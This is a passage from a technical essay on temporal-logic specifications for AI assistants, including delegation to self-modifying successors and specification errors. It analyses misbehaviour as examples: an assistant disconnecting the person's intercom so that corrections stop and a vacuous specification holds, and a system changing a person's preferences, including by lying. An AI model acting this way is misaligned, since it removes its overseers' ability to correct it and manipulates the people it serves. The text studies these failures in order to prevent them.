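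In CTL, the reading is safe for finite systems, because if every branch eventually reaches a state where p holds, every branch does so within as many steps as the system has states. The CTL formula AF AG fit excludes the assistant with the optional lapse, because AG fit is false as long as the lapse is still possible.

Kupferman and colleagues add a "prompt eventually" operator, written here as ◇ₚ, to linear temporal logic. A system satisfies a formula containing ◇ₚ if there is a single bound k such that every run satisfies the formula when ◇≤k replaces ◇ₚ. The operator adds nothing when we consider only one run, because anything that eventually happens does so after some definite number of days. Promptness is therefore a hyperproperty, a claim about the whole set of runs.

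The method for building a prompt system avoids searching for the bound k. Instead, the system must colour each day red or green, switching colours infinitely often, and every prompt "eventually" must come true by the second change of colour. If a system with n states does this, no stretch of one colour can last more than n + 1 days, because the system would repeat a state within a longer stretch and could then loop there without ever switching. Every prompt "eventually" therefore comes true within 2n + 2 days. Building and checking prompt systems are in the same complexity classes as the corresponding problems for LTL.

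Guaranteeing even an unspecified time bound requires a stronger assumption about the environment. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) makes this point about programs that share a processor. If the scheduler can delay a program without limit, the program can't in general be prompt, however fair the scheduler is in the long run. A person who is only guaranteed to object eventually is like such a scheduler, since their objection can be delayed without limit. If the person always objects within n days, the assistant settles within 3n days, whatever n is.

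The formula ◇ₚ□fit still doesn't limit how large k is, so k could be a thousand years. Someone who wants the mugs on the right shelf this month needs ◇≤30 □fit.

### Harm before learning

A system can satisfy ◇□fit, which requires only that fit eventually hold permanently, and still do harm before then, such as breaking an heirloom in the first three weeks. The obvious fix is to require ◇□fit ∧ □¬harm, which adds a clause that harm never occurs. That clause can be very hard to satisfy for a system that learns what its actions do by trying them.

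Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about such learners. Their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and never restarts. Its environment can follow any computable probability distribution. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a policy earning the maximum reward at every future step has a value of 1.

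The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still attainable tends to zero with probability 1. This standard is weak because it compares the agent only with what is still attainable. An agent that falls into a pit with no way out counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the actual environment brings the value arbitrarily close to 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. They add that their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without it.

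An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed, computable policy for m steps would cause the event with probability at least ε > 0. By the theorem, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible in this sense.

To see why, let the event be harm, and let the policy be juggling the heirloom for one step whenever the assistant dusts it.

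1. Suppose the assistant juggles only ten times, although it goes on dusting for ever.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh juggle and then gives maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, so the assistant has to become optimal there too.
3. The assistant never juggles an eleventh time, so both environments give it the same observations, and it behaves the same way in both.
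4. In the second environment, juggling at the next dusting would always have value 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the assistant's actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap doesn't shrink to zero, so the assistant isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
5. An asymptotically optimal assistant must therefore juggle infinitely often. If each juggle breaks the heirloom with probability at least ε, the chance that it survives n juggles is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

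The paper extends the argument by induction to policies of m steps. It also proves that, for agents that become optimal only on average over time, every event either happens or stops being accessible in situations that make up a positive share of all steps.

The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost a lot of power, so Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. For the heirloom, though, inaccessibility may be good, since the person can cause it by locking the heirloom away.

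◇□fit and □¬harm can both hold despite the theorem. The assistant that rules out shelves chooses only among four shelves and has no reason to juggle. It satisfies both formulas if the shelves are safe and the person objects when necessary. The conflict arises when a designer wants a learner that would become optimal in every computable environment, including those where the eleventh juggle leads to paradise.

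One reply is to require less than asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward given its prior beliefs, may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns probability ½ to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of trying it again later is below 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the first. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent never finds out. An assistant like this may leave the heirloom unharmed, but it can also keep using the wrong shelf forever.

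A mentor can do the dangerous exploring instead. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor, and defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that its probability of deferring tends to zero, while its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with inescapable traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. The theorem does not guarantee safety, because Mentee may still generalize badly and walk into a trap when it acts on its own.

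How much help an agent needs depends on what it can infer from each answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximize its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They assume that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in similar ones. They prove that, under this assumption alone, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

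They also prove a positive result under one further assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that agents could learn if mistakes were harmless. Then, as the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks and the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both tend to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor tends to zero, but perhaps very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). To halve the average shortfall this bound allows, the agent needs 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10.

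At best, these results show that the assistant is hardly more likely than its mentor to break the heirloom, which is little assurance if the mentor is careless. None of them establishes □¬harm on every run.

The remaining reply is to remove the traps, meaning the mistakes from which an agent cannot recover. Many guarantees in reinforcement learning assume an environment without them. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed for such an environment may fail catastrophically in a real one, because it disregards irreversible mistakes. But people can sometimes make the assumption true. They compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that exploring may break an arm but not a neck.

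### Defeating the assumption

The Lean proof of ◇□fit needed the fairness assumption that if mistakes keep happening, so do corrections. A designer might put this assumption into the assistant's specification:

(□◇¬fit → □◇corrected) → ◇□fit

This is weaker than it looks. If ◇□fit is false, then □◇¬fit is true, and the assumption comes down to □◇corrected. The specification is therefore equivalent to

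□◇corrected → ◇□fit

The formula holds if either the corrections eventually stop or the mugs are eventually on the right shelf for good. An assistant can therefore satisfy it by disconnecting the person's intercom on day 0, which stops the corrections, and keeping the mugs on shelf 1, the wrong shelf, for ever.

A seven-day limit on the person's silence would not help by itself. The overseer would notice the silence within a week, but a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the system would still satisfy the specification on every day it went wrong.

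The same problem arises in reactive synthesis, where a program takes a specification of the form "assumption → guarantee" and constructs a system that satisfies it. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce systems that satisfy the specification by making the assumption false.

Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way to change rows is through the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle visits the other two corners infinitely often, so it can't block the middle forever.

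The robot could do its job by waiting for the obstacle to pass and then crossing. Instead, the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot moves to the lower left corner once the obstacle has gone up, and stays there. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the specification is true, even though the robot has stopped doing its job. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

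Majumdar and colleagues add a condition they call non-conflictingness. Every finite history that the system's strategy allows must have some continuation, still following the strategy, on which the assumption holds. This is machine closure with the system's own strategy included among the rules. The assistant that disconnects the intercom violates this condition because, if the person wants shelf 3, every continuation after day 0 contains endless wrong days and no corrections.

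No LTL formula can express the condition that the assumption can still come true after every finite history. Suppose an assistant is on the wrong shelf and the person may or may not speak on any given day. The condition holds. If we remove every run except the one on which the person never speaks, the condition fails, because it depended on the runs we removed. But any LTL formula that held on every run before still holds on the one that remains. For an assumption of the form □◇p in a finite system, the CTL formula AG EF p expresses the condition, since it is true exactly when p always remains reachable.

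The repair adds little computing time. The usual algorithm for this class of specifications computes three nested least and greatest solutions, and the new one computes four. Both algorithms' running times grow at most with the square of the number of states. The class covers guarantees such as □◇fit but not ◇□fit, although the two are equivalent for an assistant that never leaves the right shelf.

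The condition guarantees only that a correction remains possible. An assistant that moves the intercom to the attic would pass, because the person could still climb the stairs. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the environment will satisfy the assumption whenever the system leaves it able to, but a person may not make the effort to climb the stairs.

They also discuss two other approaches. Obliging games require the system to achieve its guarantee whether or not the assumption holds, which is impossible in the mug example because a silent person reveals nothing. Cooperative synthesis first looks for a strategy that makes both the assumption and the guarantee true. An assistant could do this by asking every morning whether the shelf is right, as long as the person always answers.

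### Changing the person

An assistant whose arm reaches only shelf 1 can't move the mugs to shelf 3. It can still satisfy ◇□fit if it persuades the person to want them on shelf 1. Compare a run on which an assistant moves the mugs with a run on which it changes the person's mind:

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | every later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run: shelf used / shelf wanted | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
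| Second run: shelf used / shelf wanted | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| fit, on both runs | no | no | yes | yes |

Whether an LTL formula is true on a run depends only on when its atomic statements are true during that run. A formula whose only atomic statement is "fit" therefore has the same truth value on both runs, however complicated it is.

With the statements want1 to want4, a formula can express that the person's preference has changed, but not why. The person might have changed their mind without the assistant's influence, for example because a new baby made the low shelves unsafe. Under a rule that the wanted shelf must never change, this would wrongly count as the assistant's failure.

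To single out the assistant's influence, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Let "idle" be true throughout the runs on which the assistant does nothing, and let same(x, y) mean that runs x and y have the same outside events and the same wanted shelf that day. One attempt in HyperLTL is

∀x.∃y. □(idle[y] ∧ same(x, y))

The formula requires every run to have a matching idle run on which the person wants the same things in the same circumstances. This is too weak if people sometimes change their minds by chance. An assistant could push everybody towards shelf 1 and still pass, because on some idle run each of them might have come to want shelf 1 anyway. Requiring the preferences to match on all idle runs with the same outside events would be too strong, because chance alone could make them differ.

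*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares probabilities instead. It extends Markov decision processes so that each step has a state of the world and a parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change both, and each θ has its own reward function. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different probability distribution over histories of θ than doing nothing would.

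In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and gives it a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, who gives each later showing a reward of 100. If the system maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob gives at the time of each showing, showing him the theories is optimal over any period longer than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible reward functions and a permanent switch between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it could before, every optimal policy makes the switch over a long enough period. ◇□fit is an extreme case because no finite period of harm before the switch violates it. An assistant could make the person miserable for ten years while changing their mind and still satisfy the formula.

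Shortening a system's planning period isn't a reliable remedy. It can rule out influence that takes a long time to work or to produce a benefit, but it can also leave long-term harms out of the plan. Clickbait, for instance, raises engagement now and erodes trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead is rewarded for using it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

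| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at each step | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | those at the end | ignores earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | those at the start | can lock early preferences in |
| Natural shifts | those expected without the system | gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
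| Constrained real-time | current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | current ones, one step ahead | still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged | a set that the designer picks | requires the designer to know which set is right |
| ParetoUD | all those the person could come to have | may allow only inaction |

The formula ◇□fit is closest to the real-time objective, since "fit" depends on what the person wants that day. We could instead define "fit" by what they wanted on day 0. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading them, but it would have to ignore their new wishes if the baby gave them a good reason to change their mind.

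Scoring a system by people's initial preferences doesn't always remove the reason to influence them either. Another of the paper's examples is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that maximizes reward as scored by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

The last row, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it picks one for which no other is better according to some of those preferences and worse according to none. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

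Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematical structure can describe both good and bad influence. An assistant could persuade the person to want shelf 1 by lying about damp on shelf 3, or by pointing out that a toddler can reach shelf 3. The preference could change on the same day in both cases, so a test based only on preferences can't distinguish them.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) tries to separate such cases by including the person's beliefs in the model. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, so it proposes limiting that influence instead of forbidding it. The system maximizes its estimate of the person's well-being, but only among policies that meet several conditions, which the paper calls meta-preferences. One of these, epistemic integrity, requires that the expected error in the beliefs behind the person's preferences never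 increase. This condition excludes the lie about damp but allows the warning about the toddler. Applying it requires a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false, which is easier for damp than for many political questions.

Another condition, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two must stay below a fixed limit at every step, and the sum of the distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget B. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts the size of the gap, so a gap may appear suddenly as long as it stays below the limit.

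If the warning about the toddler permanently changes the person's mind, the same distance counts again every day, so on an unending run the total eventually exceeds any budget. The condition therefore works better for a limited period than for a claim about "always".

Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes. Suppose half the people want shelf 1 and half want shelf 3, and the assistant talks each group into the other's view. The average stays the same, so the measured influence is zero even though everyone has changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this because it compares whole histories of preferences.

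Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse the outcome according to the preferences they hold at the end of the period. A system could meet this condition by manipulating people, since someone manipulated into wanting shelf 1 is happy with shelf 1, so the other conditions are still needed. Kanwal and Tran describe their paper as a sketch and leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure distance and where to set the limits.

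Every comparison with a baseline also needs evidence about something that didn't happen, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant. Experiments can estimate average effects. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which staying off Facebook before the 2018 US election reduced political polarization and increased reported well-being. It doesn't show what any one participant would otherwise have believed.

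Someone must also choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor could be the baseline for an educational system, since a tutor that left its pupils unchanged would be useless. They add that doing nothing is a poor baseline where people's preferences are already changing in harmful ways, as in addiction.

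## Can an agent that trusts its successors put the good thing off for ever?

An assistant may one day write its own next version, and whether the mugs ever reach the right shelf would then depend on what that version does. A cautious designer could require the assistant to prove that a successor will behave well before handing over to it. Logicians write □p for "p is provable". When discussing such proofs, we use □ in this sense rather than for "always", and we write "always" and "eventually" in words.

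The requirement can fail in two ways. An assistant that cannot trust the proofs its successor will find cannot approve even harmless changes to itself, but if it trusts all of them, it can leave an important task to its successor, which leaves it to the next one, and so on forever.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that can express arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts that it is sound, which is written □p → p for every p, where □p means that T proves p.

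T itself cannot prove this principle unless it is inconsistent. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives a short argument. Diagonalization yields a sentence g that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability, g ↔ ¬□g. If T proved the principle, it would prove □g → g. The equivalence gives □g → ¬g, so T would prove ¬□g and therefore g. But whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, so T would also prove □g, contradicting ¬□g.

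An agent might need the principle for only a few useful sentences. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that this doesn't help: if T proves □p → p, then T already proves p. The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb Conditions:

- If T proves p, then T proves □p.
- T proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- T proves □p → □□p.

Suppose T proves □p → p. By diagonalization, there is a sentence s such that T proves s ↔ (□s → p). Roughly, s says "if this sentence is provable, then p".

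1. T proves s → (□s → p), so by the first two facts it proves □s → (□□s → □p).
2. By the third fact T proves □s → □□s, so it proves □s → □p.
3. Since T proves □p → p, it proves □s → p.
4. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves s, and therefore □s.
5. From □s and □s → p, T proves p.

If p is "0 = 1", then □p → p means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The rule for ▷ in guarded recursion has the same form as Löb's theorem.

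The argument works for any operator that satisfies the three conditions in a language with self-referring sentences. The usual logics of knowledge satisfy them and also include K p → p, so they become inconsistent when such sentences are allowed. The usual logic of belief does too, even though it assumes only that nobody believes a contradiction, not that beliefs are true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that these logics are unsuitable for agents that reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements. KLTL avoids the problem because its formulas cannot refer to themselves.

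### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 what this means for agents that modify themselves. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through it for a simple design. The agent has a fallback, a default action for every observation. A clever but untrusted component may suggest a different action if it supplies a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid. If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback in expectation.

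Now suppose that the suggested action is to rewrite the agent into a new version with the same design, the same theory T and a fallback at least as good as the old one. By reading the new code, the agent can prove that the new version will always either use its fallback or take an action that T proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the new version will do well, the agent needs

□(a is at least as good as the fallback) → a is at least as good as the fallback

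for every observation and every action a. By Löb's theorem, if T proved all these implications, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would then be the worst policy possible. So unless the fallback really is that bad, a sound T does not prove them all, and the agent cannot approve the rewrite by this argument. The designer used the same argument, from outside T, to approve the first version.

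The agent can check any particular proof for itself, so the difficulty concerns proofs it has not seen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts licensing one action with giving general permission to delegate. To give general permission, the agent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. It cannot list those judgements if the successor is more intelligent, which is the case Fallenstein and Soares address in *Vingean Reflection*.

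The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than staying as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It also can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case the machine, if it remained a Gödel machine, could later "prove" anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

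### A button that nobody presses

Suppose a designer gives the agent full trust in its successors anyway. Yudkowsky showed in 2013 how this can go wrong, in what he called the procrastination paradox. The agent's goal is that some agent presses a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which day. Each day the agent can press the button or leave it alone, in which case the same code faces the same choice the next day. It presses unless it can prove that the button will go down later anyway. It reasons as follows:

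1. If today's agent leaves the button alone, tomorrow's agent will either press it or leave it alone too.
2. Tomorrow's agent leaves it alone only if it has a proof that some later agent will press it.
3. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
4. Either way, some agent presses the button after today, so today's agent can leave it alone.

Each day's agent can reason the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. In the shelf example, pressing the button could be asking "Which shelf do you want?", which each version of the assistant leaves to the next. In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, the agent presses the button by default if it finds no proof, so an agent that could prove nothing would have achieved the goal on the first day.

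Ordinary ZFC cannot justify step 3. If ZFC is sound, the first agent presses the button. If it didn't, it would have a proof that a later agent presses. Every later agent would have the same proof, so nobody would press and the proof's conclusion would be false. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. However, the obstacle also makes the agent refuse harmless rewrites.

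Giving each agent a different theory doesn't remove the paradox. Suppose the agents use theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and each theory proves that all the next one's theorems are true. Steps 1 to 4 still work, so nobody presses the button, and each theory proves something false. The theories in such an endless chain therefore cannot be sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a chain, and Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that its theories are consistent but unsound.

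A theory can be consistent and still be wrong about whether anyone presses the button. For each day, it can prove, by simulating the agents, that nobody presses the button that day, yet it also proves that somebody presses it on some day. No finite number of the daily facts refutes that claim, just as a monitor cannot refute "eventually" from a finite record.

### Why "never" is easier to pass on

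Suppose that a computer can simulate the environment, and that a successor's theory is consistent and proves that the heirloom never breaks. If the heirloom did break one day, the theory could prove this by simulating events up to that day, and would contradict itself. So the heirloom never breaks. An agent therefore needs to trust only its successor's consistency for claims that something never happens, but consistency is not enough for claims that something eventually happens, as the button example shows.

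Fallenstein describes an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. An agent using one theory can accept whatever its successor proves in the next, provided the claim has the form "for every time t, this checkable condition holds". Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because each theory justifies trusting the next theory's proofs, not its own.

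The day-by-day equations for "always" and "eventually" show the same difference. If every agent keeps the heirloom safe on its own day, the heirloom never breaks. But an agent that defers has checked only that the equation for "eventually" holds on its own day. The greatest solution also satisfies that equation, and it includes the history in which nobody presses.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows the same effect with probabilities. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Let Aᵢ mean that agent i presses the button, and let Bᵢ mean that agent i or a later one does, so Bᵢ is "Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁". Agent i must press if the oracle gives Bᵢ₊₁ a probability below 1, and otherwise it may do either. If some Bᵢ had a probability below 1, then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, so agent i would press and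 Bᵢ would have probability 1, which is a contradiction. Every Bᵢ therefore has probability 1. But then no agent is required to press, and the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to a press even if every agent leaves the button alone.

### Limiting the hand-overs

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. In the button problem, seven agents defer and the eighth, which uses T₀, presses the button. The drawback is that this argument allows the agent to rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein and Soares call this solution unsatisfactory.

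A first agent that uses all the theories Tₙ together can approve a successor at any level n, so nobody has to fix the number of hand-overs beforehand. That number is still finite, and every hand-over still weakens the theory. *Strongly-normalising agents* (Bak, 2015) quotes the four goals that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set for such agents. The first is an endless sequence of agents whose trusted mathematics never drops below a chosen level.

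The designer can instead limit the number of times the agents put the task off. A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* observes that the paradox needs a chain of successors that doesn't use up any limited resource. Suppose that each agent inherits a whole number, must lower it whenever it doesn't press the button, and must press without looking for a proof when the number reaches zero. As in any ranking argument, the number can't fall for ever, so some agent presses the button. Rewrites after the press don't lower the number, and if the task recurs, completing it can reset the number.

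Each successor has to follow this rule, but agents can pass it down an endless chain because "no agent ever breaks the rule" is a claim that something never happens. A deadline is the special case in which the number counts the days left. Someone has to choose the starting number, and the agents may use all of it. If the assistant may put off its question 30 times, the person may have to wait 30 days.

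Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it comes, but it sets no deadline. Fallenstein and Soares replace the agent's goal with a discounted sum of rewards, where each reward is between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite total. If the weight on day t is 0.9ᵗ, for example, all rewards after day 50 add at most about 0.05, out of a possible total of 10. An agent can therefore compare two policies by looking at longer and longer finite periods and allowing for the most that later rewards could add. If the rewards and weights are computable, "this policy is at least as good" becomes a claim that a checkable condition holds for every such period. Sound theories can pass on claims of this kind indefinitely.

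Discounting also changes the goal, because a button press in the distant future becomes almost worthless. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies could last long enough to be almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. If someone answers no, a discounted goal doesn't match what they want.

### Trust without proof

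*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes leaving the trust outside the logic. An agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, although it cannot prove this, and it can extend the same belief to another agent's proofs. This is a reasonable account of how an agent should treat a proof it has received. But if the agent also relies in advance on every proof its successors might find, the button problem returns, because the informal argument works wherever the trust comes from.

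Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that this logic is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them as it computes. The probability of each statement converges, and the limit is 1 only if the underlying theory proves the statement. This can be enough to guarantee that somebody presses the button. Suppose that on day n the agent defers only if "somebody presses on some day" has a probability above n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. If nobody ever pressed, a sound theory could not prove the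 statement, so its probability would converge to a limit below 1. The rising threshold would eventually pass that probability and the agent would press, contradicting the assumption that nobody ever does.

The argument fails with a fixed threshold of 0.99, because the probability could settle at 0.995 while every agent defers. Even the rising threshold doesn't limit how long the agents can wait, and every successor has to keep raising it on schedule.

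Self-trust can also depend on how an agent searches for an action. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents in which self-trust succeeds, but for reasons the post calls fragile. The trust breaks down if an agent has to consider a disastrous option before it has correctly worked out what continuing the chain would lead to. The post concludes that such reasoning is not a robust foundation for agents that reason about more intelligent successors.

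The agents in Bak's draft work in a typed language in which every program terminates. An agent knows a proposition only if it has a proof of it, which is a program of the right type. A successor inherits all its predecessor's proofs, and an agent can also accept a proof from anyone else after checking its type. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because no agent has to assert that everything another agent proves is true.

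That works for proofs that already exist, but the obstacle concerns proofs that a successor has yet to find. For future behaviour, the draft uses a function that gives each agent's program a whole-number score, and requires the successor's program to score at least as high by its predecessor's standards. An exact copy scores the same, so an endless chain of identical agents that never press the button meets the requirement. A number that had to fall with each deferral would exclude the chain, which is how Lively RaTT's type for "eventually" excludes it. Bak's draft breaks off at the section on how agents reflect on their values, which contains only a note about what to explain.

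### Agents that do not prove things

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the whole approach, arguing that an agent that relies on proofs still has to assume prior probabilities for different environments, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code when an agent needs very high confidence. This defence is weaker for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers that its source code does not explain.

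Current self-modifying systems generally don't use such proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that raise their scores on software benchmarks. The paper reports that an agent's score can be a poor predictor of how much it can improve itself further. Löb's theorem doesn't stop such an agent from rewriting itself, because the agent doesn't need a proof to do so. But a good score on a finite test doesn't show that some later version will do what the current one has put off.

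In the later theoretical work *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties persist when agents that maximize expected utility can modify themselves. The concern is that an agent that starts out safe might remove its own safeguards or manipulate people into removing them.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification a system makes to itself should carry a proof, and suggests that progress in verification and language models makes this worth revisiting. If a checker that the system can't modify examines every proof, the system doesn't have to establish in advance that all its successors will reason soundly. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also mentions restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators* favours research that assumes a fixed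 "meta level" in the learning algorithm, because this might make desirable properties easier to prove. However, the system can't improve the fixed part. The proofs must also cover the right claim, since proving that each change does no harm doesn't show that anyone will ever press the button.

Training could produce a learned system that defers endlessly, but Löb's theorem does not imply that it will. One commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that infinite deferral could happen in real life. Real chains of successors end, but an agent may not know that it is the last one. For example, if each version of the assistant leaves the question about shelves to the next, and the manufacturer discontinues the product after version 9, no version ever asks the person where the mugs should go.

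## Do people and language models write these formulas correctly?

The kernel of a proof assistant can check every step of a machine-written proof of ◇□fit, but it can't check that ◇□fit is the claim the household needed. Somebody has to check that separately, and there is more of this checking to do as machines write more of the proofs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis, argues that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore wants tools that help people state their goals, and tools that show edge cases and hidden assumptions in what they have written.

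Nothing in a wrong formula shows that it is wrong. If a designer wants ◇□fit but writes □◇fit, a model checker will approve the assistant that rotates through the shelves forever, because that assistant satisfies □◇fit.

### Reading and writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) recall in *Little Tricky Logic* that their research began at a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

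In the first round of their study, the researchers collected confusing examples from 90 students on a logic course, who wrote questions about LTL and answered one another's. They then tested 57 students from the following year, 29 other researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

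In a follow-up, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, put similar questions to students on two other courses and to people at a research symposium on temporal logic. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies:

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
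| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course, a little later | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students on a course about self-programming agents | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on that course a year later | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 20% | 34% |

The groups did not all get the same questions, and the last three also answered questions about finite traces, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium respondents may have rushed. But every group found writing formulas, which designers have to do, harder than reading them.

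The most common mistake in the first study was leaving out an "always". In the mug example, someone might write ¬fit → ◇corrected to mean "whenever the shelf is wrong, a correction eventually comes". Without □ in front, this formula requires a correction only if the shelf is wrong on day 0. If the shelf is right on day 0, the formula holds even if the shelf is wrong on every later day and no correction ever comes.

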